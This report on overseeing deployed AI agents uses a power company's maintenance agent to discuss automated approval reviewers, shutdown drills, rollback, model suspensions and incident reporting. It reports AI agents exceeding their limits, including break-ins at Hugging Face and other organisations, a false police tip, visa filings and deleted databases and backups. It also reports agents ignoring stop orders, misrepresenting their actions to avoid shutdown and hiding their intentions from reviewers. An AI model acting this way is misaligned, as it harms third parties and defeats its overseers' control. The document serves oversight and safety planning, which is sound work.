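A second model can handle most requests for approval. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 720 would have interrupted a user. An automated reviewer approved 713 of these and refused 7. After the refusals, the agent found a safer alternative in 4 cases and asked the user about the other 3. In tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases of an agent doing more than it should.

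Trębacz and colleagues warn that such a reviewer offers no guarantees, because attackers can mislead it and a model that hides its intentions may send it harmless-looking requests. Willison accepts that Anthropic's automated check is better than constant human approval, but notes that it missed 11% of dangerous commands. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

People may also pay more attention to plans than to single actions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Users probably rejected some plans as a matter of taste, but a planner who reads the week's repair schedule can at least see that it leaves out transformer 41. The company would then need software to make the agent follow the approved plan.

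A request for approval should show what the action will do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends making an action's consequences and reversibility clearer. When asking to close a work order, the maintenance agent could show the planner "Close repair: transformer 41" directly above "Technician's report: transformer 14". These details should come from the database and the email, not from the agent's summary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind's warning that attackers may use harmless-looking summaries or try to wear reviewers down with requests.

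Salerno and colleagues also advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may reflect fatigue. They want users to be able to reject a whole approach as well as a single action. Otherwise, if a planner refuses an order for 50 bearings, the agent may try two orders for 25 each.

For the few decisions that matter most, the company could have the planner choose before seeing the agent's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. But choosing first takes longer, so it wouldn't suit 200 requests a day.

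*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers between tasks, choosing people with the expertise to judge the work, and keeping approval away from anyone who benefits from it. For example, a maintenance manager with a target for closing repairs shouldn't approve the closures.

The same paper suggests planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. If the power company added two wrong orders a day to the 200 requests, it would have 60 test results after 30 days. If reviewers caught 45, their true catch rate for mistakes of that kind would probably be between 63% and 84%. The purchasing system would have to discard the planted orders even when a reviewer approved them.

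## Stopping, undoing and replacing a system

If the power company finds that its maintenance agent is doing harm, it has to stop the agent, repair the damage and get the work done some other way. Replacing the agent can take months, even when the company can stop it in minutes.

### How much to stop

If the company stops too little, the fault keeps running. If it stops too much, it halts work that was going well.

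| What stops | Example | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| **One task** | A planner cancels the agent's plan for one substation | The agent's other jobs, including any with the same mistake |
| **One agent's credentials** | The company's systems refuse every request from the maintenance agent | The company's other agents, and orders already with suppliers |
| **One deployer's service** | The host closes the power company's account | Other customers' agents |
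| **One model version** | The developer withdraws a version from everyone | Other versions, and copies outside the developer's control |
| **A supplier's whole service** | A government bans one developer's models | Other developers' models |

If the agent keeps closing the wrong repairs, the company should usually revoke the agent's credentials first. It can do this without asking a supplier, and its other agents can keep working. If the fault turns out to be in the model, those agents may have it too.

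A proposed US law would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down high-risk systems. Popovski, a policy adviser at the Governance Institute of Australia, objects that relying on a "big red button" undermines accountability, and that preventing agents from acting badly matters more. Prevention is better where it works, but the power company still needs a way to stop the agent when prevention fails.

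### Shutting down the maintenance agent

A full shutdown has more steps than closing a program.

1. **Revoke the agent's credentials.** Staff also end its open sessions, because some systems check credentials only when a session begins.
2. **Switch off whatever starts it.** A timer or an incoming email could launch the agent again.
3. **Hold the queues.** Suppose the agent has left 12 orders in the purchasing system to go out at 6 pm. The purchasing system will send them whether or not the agent is still running.
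4. **Stop any agents it created.** The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance recommends regularly comparing the register of approved agents with those actually running. It also recommends an expiry time for any authority that one agent passes to another.
5. **Look for copies.** A team may have set up a copy for a trial, and a backup server may start another when the main one stops responding. The Australian Government's *Decommission* standard requires agencies to shut down individual agents securely, as well as decommissioning the computers they used.
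6. **Save the records.** Investigators will need the logs and the agent's memory, so staff copy both before anyone reinstalls the software.
7. **Check from outside.** Staff watch the maintenance database and the purchasing system for new changes under the agent's name.
8. **Give the work to people.** Planners need a list of unfinished jobs and a warning about which recent entries may be wrong.

Revoking the credentials comes first because it also cuts off any copy that shares the agent's identity.

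Stopping an agent suddenly can cause harm. If the maintenance agent is stopped after it has booked a crew but before it has ordered the part, the crew will arrive with nothing to fit. The six agencies' guidance recommends designing agents so that they can lose some functions and keep others. The maintenance agent might lose its permission to place orders and send crews but continue drafting schedules for a planner to release.

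The return to manual work may be the hardest step. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 repair jobs a day and a planner needs ten minutes for each. Doing them all by hand would take 167 hours, a day's work for 21 planners. If the company now employs only five, they can handle 240 jobs a day and the other 760 must wait. The company therefore needs to decide in advance which repairs come first. Planners who haven't drawn up a schedule by hand in two years may also need more than ten minutes per job. The company could find out how long they take by working without the agent for one day every few months.

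### Shutdown without the model's help

The easiest way to stop an agent is to tell it to stop. That often works, but it relies on the agent, which may be the part at fault. The agent that deleted a safety researcher's emails carried on after she told it to stop. The joint guidance warns that an agent may also misrepresent what it is doing to avoid being shut down. An agent could even miss the instruction by accident, for instance if it receives the message only after finishing a long series of calls.

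Revoking credentials avoids these problems because the purchasing system then rejects the agent's orders, whatever the model writes. The company should keep the revocation controls somewhere the agent can't reach, because revoking a credential achieves little if the agent can issue itself a new one.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a test called a stand-down drill. An organisation tells an agent to stand down, then checks that it has stopped all activity and can no longer access any systems. The organisation also has to run the drill on agents working as a team, since tests of one agent at a time can miss what several do together. An agent should get no access to real systems until it passes.

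The power company could hold a drill on a quiet Sunday. It would give practice jobs to the maintenance, warehouse and crew-booking agents, leave some orders in a queue, and then cut off the maintenance agent without warning. Staff would note when any system last accepted a call from the agent and try its old credentials from another computer. They would keep watching for a day in case something restarted it.

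The proposal mixes two tests by requiring both agents that "will obey an order to stop" and proof that they have lost access. Drills are poor evidence of obedience. Even if an agent obeys in all 20 drills, the company can rule out only a failure rate above about 14%, and the agent may behave differently when it recognises a drill. But a few drills can show whether revoking its access works, if they cover every system and nobody changes the set-up afterwards.

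### How delay adds to the harm

An agent goes on acting until somebody notices a problem, decides to stop it and cuts it off. If it causes harm at a steady rate, then

harmful actions = harmful actions per minute × (minutes to detect + minutes to decide + minutes to revoke)

The maintenance agent makes about 625 calls in 45 minutes. At its usual rate of one harmful call in 10,000, probably none of them would be harmful. But if a faulty update raised that rate to one in ten, about 60 would be.

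| Situation | Detect | Decide | Revoke | Harmful calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting point** | 30 min | 10 min | 5 min | 63 |
| **Person on duty may stop the agent without asking** | 30 min | 1 min | 5 min | 50 |
| **Old credentials work for another 15 minutes** | 30 min | 10 min | 20 min | 83 |
| **Software stops the agent automatically** | 5 min | none | 1 min | 8 |
| **Nobody notices for 12 hours** | 720 min | 10 min | 5 min | 1,021 |

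The six agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, but the trigger is hard to choose. The power company's monitor raises 102 alerts a day, nearly all of them false, so stopping the agent at every alert would interrupt it about every 14 minutes. Five alerts within five minutes would be a better trigger. The faulty update would produce about seven in that time if the monitor catches these mistakes as reliably as it catches other mistakes, whereas the normal average is well below one.

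A fast shutdown does little about rare mistakes. If the agent makes its usual two harmful calls a day and the company takes three weeks to notice, the agent will have made about 42 by then, whether revoking its access takes five minutes or one. For mistakes like these, the company needs better detection and good records of what to repair.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best-documented example of a system being stopped slowly involves ordinary trading software. Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm lost more than $460 million after a fault on August 1, 2012. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

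#### The fault

Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In late July the firm installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth and nobody checked. That server still had code for a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the old function's on-switch, so orders meant for the new code activated the old code on the eighth server.

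The old function had once counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. A change in 2005 had disconnected the count, and Knight hadn't retested the function. When the market opened, the server processed 212 customer orders and kept sending new orders for each. In about 45 minutes it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost an average of around $10 million a minute.

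#### The response

Starting at 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the disabled function. The market didn't open until 9:30, so staff had time to respond, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, senior staff quickly saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop any orders. The screen didn't show the limit, so staff had to know it. They also couldn't quickly tell where the position came from, because the account held trades from several sources.

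Knight noticed something wrong almost at once and spent most of the 45 minutes working out what to do. It had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, and its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. If they had disconnected it after five minutes, the loss might have been about $50 million, assuming it built up evenly. Instead, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse.

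#### The rule for brokers

Knight was already subject to a rule on such failures, the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010 for brokers and dealers that send orders directly to exchanges. The table compares the rule with what the power company might do.

| Requirement | What Knight lacked | Equivalent for the maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Block orders that exceed a preset limit for the whole firm** | An automatic link between its limits and its orders | The purchasing system refuses orders above $20,000 a day |
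| **Block orders with the wrong price or size, and duplicates** | A comparison of orders leaving the router with those entering it | The purchasing system refuses a second fan for the same repair |
| **Keep written procedures** | Guidance on when to disconnect a system | A named person may stop the agent, with a written threshold for doing so |
| **Review the controls every year, with the chief executive's certification** | A review of what would happen if the router failed | A yearly stand-down drill, with the results signed by an executive |

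One of Knight's trading groups already had software that stopped certain strategies when their losses passed a limit, but the router had no automatic stop. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. The SEC criticised Knight for fixing only that problem without asking which other systems might send wrong orders.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) had brought under the rule. The rule had been in force for more than a year when the failure happened, but it didn't prevent it. Knight's staff had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. A power company could make the same mistake by testing that its $5,000 order limit works without checking what happens if the agent places 1,000 orders below it.

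### What remains after the agent stops

Stopping the agent doesn't reopen the repairs it has wrongly closed. The company can reverse some of the agent's actions and compensate for others at a cost, but it can do neither for the rest.

| Type of action | Example | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| **Reversible** | The agent closed the wrong work order two minutes ago | Reopen it |
| **Can be compensated for** | The agent sent a crew to the wrong site | Pay the crew and send them again |
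| **Neither** | The agent emailed the crews' home addresses to a stranger | Warn the crews and limit further harm |

An action can move down the table as time passes. Closing the order for transformer 41 can be undone until the transformer burns out. The company can cancel an order for the wrong bearing for free before sending it, but may have to pay a fee once the supplier ships the bearing. So the company could hold the agent's non-urgent orders for an hour before sending them. If it usually takes 45 minutes to catch a faulty agent, most of its bad orders would still be in the queue.

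Rollback means returning a system to an earlier version or state. The joint guidance recommends keeping earlier versions of an agent so that an organisation can return to one it knows is good. Rollback does not undo what the agent has already done. If the faulty version wrongly closed 40 repairs, the older version will find them closed in the database and plan no work on them. Similarly, OpenAI withdrew the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, but people may already have followed the advice it gave.

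If the company also restores the database at 3 pm from its midnight backup, it loses 15 hours of technicians' correct entries along with the agent's mistakes. It would usually do better to list everything the faulty version changed and check each entry. If the agent changed 2,000 records in a day, checking them at one minute each would take about 33 hours. The company can make this list only if the logs record the agent's actions under its own identity.

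The backups also have to be out of the agent's reach, since the agent at PocketOS deleted the company's backups as well as its live database. Companies should also practise the rollback. Knight's technicians assumed that removing the new code would return the servers to a safe state, but the fault was in the older version.

### When many organisations use the same few models

If only one power company has to switch off its agent, it might hire temporary planners, but there won't be enough planners if 50 companies have to do so on the same evening because their agents all use the same model. Similarly, if the model misreads one manufacturer's part numbers, all 50 companies may order the same wrong bearing, and the manufacturer may run out of it.

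A second model is less useful as a check if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two models monitor the agent's 730 harmful calls a year, and each misses 5% of them. If their errors are unrelated, both miss a call 0.25% of the time, so about two calls a year would get past both. If they always miss the same calls, about 37 would. The true figure for any two models is probably in between, and the company can estimate it by testing both on the same planted harmful calls.

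A backup supplier can fail at the same time as the main one. If two developers rent computers from the same cloud company, an outage there would stop both models. Renting one model through two cloud companies protects against a cloud outage, but not against the developer withdrawing the model.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's customers experienced such a withdrawal in June 2026. On June 9, the company released a new model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. On Friday, June 12, the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the order as 5:21 pm in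 Washington.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched off both models for everyone. Even an American power company with only American staff, which the order didn't target, would have lost access to Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's briefing, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality.

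#### The cause

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic argued that the finding was minor because several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, and every model it tested could reproduce the report's one example of exploiting a flaw. It also warned that recalling models over such narrow findings would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

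This is mostly Anthropic's account. The order gave no details of the government's security concern, so outsiders can't judge whether officials knew of something more serious. Even if Anthropic is right about the danger, its customers couldn't have known that Friday evening how long the suspension would last.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and most customers regained access on July 1. Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 earlier, following government approval on June 26. Customers who rented Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer than those who used Anthropic's own service.

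#### The effect on customers

There is little public evidence of how much work customers lost. Anthropic's other models kept working, and few customers could have rebuilt their systems around Fable 5 in the three days it had been available. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) describes businesses in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region as locked out of their AI infrastructure for 19 days with no recourse, which seems too strong for most of them. Suspending a model that companies had used for a year would probably have done far more damage.

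The service also came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. When the classifier blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If the maintenance agent ran on Fable 5, it might therefore use two models in one afternoon, only one of which the outside laboratory had examined. McCann adds that standard business accounts now had to buy usage credits to use Fable 5.

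Alex Szabo, the founder of TeakCharge, told McCann that customers should "plan a second model into the contract". The power company would also have to test that model in advance. Its plan for a new version requires a 30-day trial on 5% of jobs, which is longer than the suspension lasted. Without a tested backup, it would have had to choose between an untried model and five overworked planners. Keeping a backup ready costs money because every change to the agent's instructions or tools needs testing on both models.

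An open-weight model on the company's own computers is the backup a supplier would find hardest to withdraw. It may be less capable, but the company could reserve it for urgent repairs.

### The Pentagon's wind-down of Claude

The Pentagon had much longer to prepare than Fable 5's customers. On February 27, 2026, after the dispute over limits on military use, it announced that it would stop using Claude within six months, but stopping took longer than that.

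Some civilian agencies moved much faster. The Department of Health and Human Services had given Claude to all its staff in December. On the day of the president's order, the department told them it was disabling the product, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. The main reason is presumably that these agencies had built less around the model than the Pentagon had. Staff who use a chat assistant can switch to another one, but at the Pentagon, Claude was also part of Maven, a Palantir platform that analyses intelligence and helps select targets.

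Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir as saying it was "simple to swap out the models". But staff had to disconnect each link between Claude and other software separately, and any replacement needed security approval before it could run on a classified network. In March, the Pentagon's head of AI said it would take more than a month even to start moving operations in Iran to other models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

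Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) gives more detail from officials and contractors, most of them anonymous. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven because many of Maven's prompts and workflows were built with Claude's coding tool. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

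The Pentagon's account is more positive. Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic, said the Pentagon was installing the alternatives with minimal disruption, according to MeriTalk. Many of the anonymous critics preferred Claude, so neither side was neutral. The transition finished sooner than Saunders's estimate suggested. No one has published figures on how much work the Pentagon lost or how well the replacements perform.

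The original deadline for the Pentagon to stop using Anthropic's products passed at the end of August. A government lawyer then said that the Pentagon intended to finish by September 30, according to Outlook Business. After the appeals court's ruling of September 25, a spokesperson confirmed that the Pentagon had stopped using the products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Staff had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, a BBC report in Spanish. The BBC couldn't establish the reason for the delay.

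Some of the delay was deliberate. Military Times reports that some staff put off replacing Claude because they were still building workflows with it. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly in the hope that the government and Anthropic would settle. That hope had some basis, since on March 26 a judge suspended the ban on federal agencies' use of Claude, and the General Services Administration put it back on its shared platform, as Harris and Cho recount in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The health department had kept its users' history when it disabled Claude, which would make returning easier. A customer leaving a supplier should likewise keep its prompts and test cases, which will also help it test the replacement.

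Contractors have to follow decisions like these too. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that those who rely on Anthropic's models for government work risk breaching their contracts and having their services disrupted. If the power company supplied electricity to a military base, it might have to check whether its use of the maintenance agent counted as government work.

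People also have to learn how the new model fails. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies automation bias, told Scientific American she worried that the risk of such bias would be slightly higher early in the change, when staff will be checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones. Planners who had used the maintenance agent for a year might know to check its equipment numbers. If the new model got those right but misread dates, they could approve a month of late inspections before anyone noticed. The company could reduce this risk by showing planners the new model's mistakes from testing before they start using it.

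## Detecting and reporting incidents

After the power company has stopped its maintenance agent and reopened the repairs the agent wrongly closed, other companies may still be running the same model with the same fault. They can avoid the mistake only if somebody tells them about it. In 2026, developers published unusually detailed accounts of what their models had done to other people's systems, but the affected organisations often didn't hear until weeks or months later.

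### Five cases and their delays

The table's dates for Hugging Face come from OpenAI's technical report, and its dates for the first three breaches by Claude models come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic described the fourth breach in a later assessment. The dates for the visa applications come from *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

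| Case | Event | Developer knew | Affected party told | Published | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face** | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI | Hugging Face; OpenAI later traced it to its own agents |
| **Claude models breach three organisations** | From April | July 24 | July 27 (two of the three) | July 30 | Anthropic, reviewing old records |
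| **A Claude model commits a fourth breach** | January | August | By September | September | Anthropic, gathering records for METR |
| **Claude files 20 US visa applications** | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | October 8 | October 9 | Anthropic, reviewing old records |
| **Claude sends police a false murder tip** | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 | Anthropic, reviewing old records |

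The Philadelphia police gave the September 28 and October 7 dates, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). PJ Media is partisan and puts the August visa applications in the wrong year, but The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* also reports that the police heard from Anthropic that week.

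The next table gives the delays, with ranges where a source names only a month or part of one.

| Case | Event to developer knowing | Developer knowing to affected party told | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face** | 7 days | Same day | 7 days |
| **Three breaches (earliest)** | About 3 to 4 months | 3 days | About 3 to 4 months |
| **Fourth breach** | 6 to 8 months | Not published | 6 to 9 months |
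| **Visa applications (August)** | 3 to 9 weeks | 1 to 2½ weeks | 5 to 10 weeks |
| **Police tip** | 72 days | 9 days | 81 days |

The Philadelphia police called the 81-day delay "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 of those days to notice what its model had done. It already had the records but hadn't searched them.

OpenAI's seven days look good by comparison, but the company had earlier warnings. On May 26, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, a security alert led staff to the test in question, and they decided not to stop it. On July 5, staff found that agents had taken over an internal system. Staff took the system offline, and similar tests resumed two days later. OpenAI says that the people in charge of incident response didn't understand the significance of what the agents were doing, and that some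 of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the signals as warnings the company missed or failed to act on.

Outsiders have examined only part of this history. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research firm, to analyse only July 7 to 13. Their 91-page report therefore doesn't assess the decisions made in May and June.

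#### How one disclosure led to others

Hugging Face published its account on July 16 without knowing whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI made the connection four days later and published its own account on July 21. Anthropic began reviewing its tests on July 23 in response to that account. That review and its extensions uncovered the other four cases in the table. Without Hugging Face's post, the organisations that Claude had breached might still not know.

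Finding the incidents was difficult even with complete records. Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. It missed a set of runs with internet access that included the fourth breach, and staff noticed the omission in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, passed 9.2 million of them to a second check by Claude, and found nothing else as serious. A further search for milder cases found the visa applications and the police tip.

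Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had also meddled with government websites, including those of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Developers don't always find such cases first. The Insider, a Russian news site, reports that Transluce, an outside laboratory, recorded a failed attack on the Education Department's website by agents presumably linked to OpenAI.

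### What tests can show about deployed systems

All five cases in the table arose in developers' own tests. In the break-ins, the developers had told their models to attack practice targets and had switched off safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI says the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT can reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure in such tests more than a hundredfold. Anthropic says the classifiers on its released model Fable 5 would have blocked the first three breaches. Both claims come from tests the companies ran on their own systems after the incidents.

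The power company therefore can't use these cases to estimate how often its agent will misbehave. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs led to the first three breaches, or about one in 23,500, but the maintenance agent's work doesn't involve looking for ways into other people's computers. The cases are better evidence about detection. A developer kept complete logs for months without noticing a break-in, and there is no evidence that it would read a power company's logs more closely.

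The police tip is closer to ordinary use. It came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a low-cost model already on the market, and nobody had asked it to attack anything. It had been told to carry out example tasks on random web pages, and on a page about an unsolved murder it filled in the form for witnesses. According to The Business Times, its instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive but didn't mention forms. A maintenance agent could make the same mistake by sending a supplier a made-up order as an example.

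Failures in customers' live systems, such as the databases that agents deleted at Replit and PocketOS, show what an agent does with real permissions and real data. The victims were using the agents and soon noticed that their data had gone. But the public hears about such cases mainly when somebody chooses to describe them, so they can't show how often agents fail. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from publications by Anthropic and OpenAI, and two more that companies shared anonymously. METR believes most of the 24 published incidents happened in real use.

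Anthropic also has evidence from a simulated reconstruction of one breach, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. This suggests that the newer models are less reckless, but Anthropic doubts how far the figures apply outside the simulation.

### Victims who don't know an AI was involved

Organisations harmed by somebody else's agent may lack the logs and supplier contract that a deployer has when its own agent fails. One of Anthropic's breaches affected a security company that the model had no information about and had not targeted. The two organisations that Anthropic got in touch with in July had not noticed the intrusions.

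Hugging Face noticed the break-in and recognised it as the work of an AI agent, but didn't know whose. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to ask whether the break-in had exposed OpenAI's data. Three days later, the two companies compared the stolen credentials and found they were investigating the same attack.

The police had less information. The tip read like a message from a cautious witness who had left the name and contact details blank, and the website's filter treated it as spam. If a detective had read it, they would have found no sign that it came from a machine or was connected to Anthropic.

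Suppose another company's test agent emails the power company to report a fault on transformer 14. The maintenance agent books a crew, who find nothing wrong. The power company's log shows an email from an unfamiliar address, so the company probably concludes that somebody made a mistake. It won't complain to the developer because it doesn't know that an AI developer was involved. Such incidents would be easier to report if agents identified themselves and their operators, and if each developer had a public address for complaints from strangers. But an agent that has gone beyond its task may not identify itself, so the developer also has to search its own records for messages and forms its models have sent.

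### What a useful report contains

If an update leads the maintenance agent to close 40 repairs that nobody has done, the power company's report should give:

- when the agent closed the first repair, when staff noticed and when they stopped it;
- the model version, the host, the agent's instructions and the permissions it had;
- whether this happened in live use, a trial or a simulation, and which safeguards were on;
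- what the logs and the database show, kept apart from the agent's own explanation;
- which equipment and customers the mistake affected, and what the company has put right;
- what is still a guess, and when the company will send an update.

Anthropic's reports show why the agent's explanation should be treated separately. In July the company wrote that its models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the exercise, and that the incidents were closer to operational failures than failures of the models. In September it withdrew much of this, after a closer study suggested that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. It also said it had wanted to disclose quickly, which was reasonable because the affected organisations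 needed to know about the intrusions more than they needed to know why the models had carried them out.

OpenAI (2026) also published in stages. It issued its first notice the day after it linked its agents to the attack. A week later it added that the agents had used accounts on four other services, and it released the full technical report four weeks after that. A company that waited until it understood everything would leave others exposed.

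#### From the deployer to other users

The power company's report should go first to the developer, because only the developer can tell whether the fault is in the model. If the power company rents the model through a cloud provider, the report may have to go through the provider's support desk. The developer then looks for the same mistake among its other customers, as far as their contracts let it read their traffic, and warns them. The report also goes to an authority, which can compare cases from different developers and follow up if the developer does nothing. Finally, somebody removes the names and publishes a warning that other utilities can act on, such as "check equipment numbers after the November update".

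Reports can be delayed or withheld at each stage. The power company may not want its regulator to learn that it lost track of 40 repairs, and the developer may not want to alarm its customers. Removing names can also remove useful details. Anthropic withheld the names of organisations in its October report at the request of some of those affected. According to Engadget, this was to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. However, an agency with the same weakness may not realise that the warning applies to it.

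Public databases partly make up for this. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that distinguishes incidents, where an AI system has led to harm, from hazards, where it plausibly could. Its entry on the first three breaches, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), has an AI-generated summary that lists misconfigured test environments as the cause, which was Anthropic's account in July before the company revised it. Such databases are useful for finding cases but need updating when accounts of an incident are revised.

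*Growth of AI makes legislation necessary to expand safety measures* (Barnabi, 2024) reports that in 2024 two US senators proposed a voluntary public database of AI incidents and near misses. Congress didn't pass the bill. A near miss for the power company would be an order for 50 wrong bearings that the purchasing system rejected. Nobody has to report it because it caused no harm, but another utility without that check would want to know about it.

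### Reporting duties and deadlines

Laws on reporting differ in what counts as an incident as well as in how fast a company has to report it.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | What counts | Deadline | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, high-risk systems** | The system's provider, to a national authority | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
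| **EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models** | Developer, to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| **California, SB 53** | Developers of the largest models, to the state's emergency office | Death or injury from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
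| **New York, RAISE Act** | Large developers, to the state | Much as in California | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| **US critical infrastructure, CIRCIA** | Operators such as power companies, to CISA | Substantial cyber incidents, such as a serious loss of data or disruption of operations | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | When CISA's final rule takes effect |

In 2024, CISA proposed a rule to implement the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). The agency later aimed to finish the rule by May 2026.

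The definitions would exclude much of what happened in 2026. The visa applications and the police tip did not kill or injure anyone, so California's law would almost certainly not have required a report. The attack on Hugging Face might have been reportable under the EU's voluntary code, which allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. CIRCIA covers attacks on the power company's computers, but if an agent uses its own valid credentials to close the wrong work order, it has not clearly caused a cyber incident, even if transformer 41 later burns out.

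The EU rules would require the power company to report a serious incident to both the provider and the authorities, but only if its agent counts as high-risk. AI used as a safety component in electricity supply is high-risk under the law, but a planning tool may not be. The American laws in the table require reports to a government office, but they don't require anyone to tell the organisation whose computers the model entered. Other laws may require that, for instance if personal data has leaked.

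Shorter deadlines would have done little to reduce the delays of 2026, because deadlines generally run from when a company discovers the incident or has good reason to believe it happened. Anthropic told two of the breached organisations three days after it identified the breaches, roughly as a 72-hour rule would require, but by then they had gone about three months without knowing. A 72-hour deadline would have cut the delay over the police tip from 81 days to 75. If Anthropic had also searched its records every week, the police would have heard within about 10 days.

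A reporting deadline that starts at discovery can discourage companies from looking for incidents, because a developer that never reviews its old tests has nothing to report. After Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, the police publicly reprimanded it. Rules that require companies to report incidents therefore also need to require companies to search for them.

### The Super Intelligence Force

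President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026, to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Five days earlier, six technology companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments on internal controls and outside checks, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

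The Force's first public demand followed Anthropic's disclosures of October 9. Its leaders said AI companies must disclose incidents immediately, repair the harm and help the affected organisations prevent a recurrence. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they said in the statement published by Curi and colleagues. The statement cited no statute, set no deadline in days and named no penalty. According to CNA, Clayton later said the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing. These agencies would have to rely on existing laws, which mostly don't require such reports. The demand goes further than the state laws in one useful respect, because it includes telling the affected organisations.

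At its first meeting, on October 15, the Force set up three committees. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, leads the one on reporting and response. His job includes creating ways for developers to give the government early warnings and systematic notice of breaches. On October 17, Clayton said that a timely and comprehensive reporting process was a central priority and that the Force was considering making it mandatory, according to MeriTalk. He also said that companies are responsible if their products hack websites.

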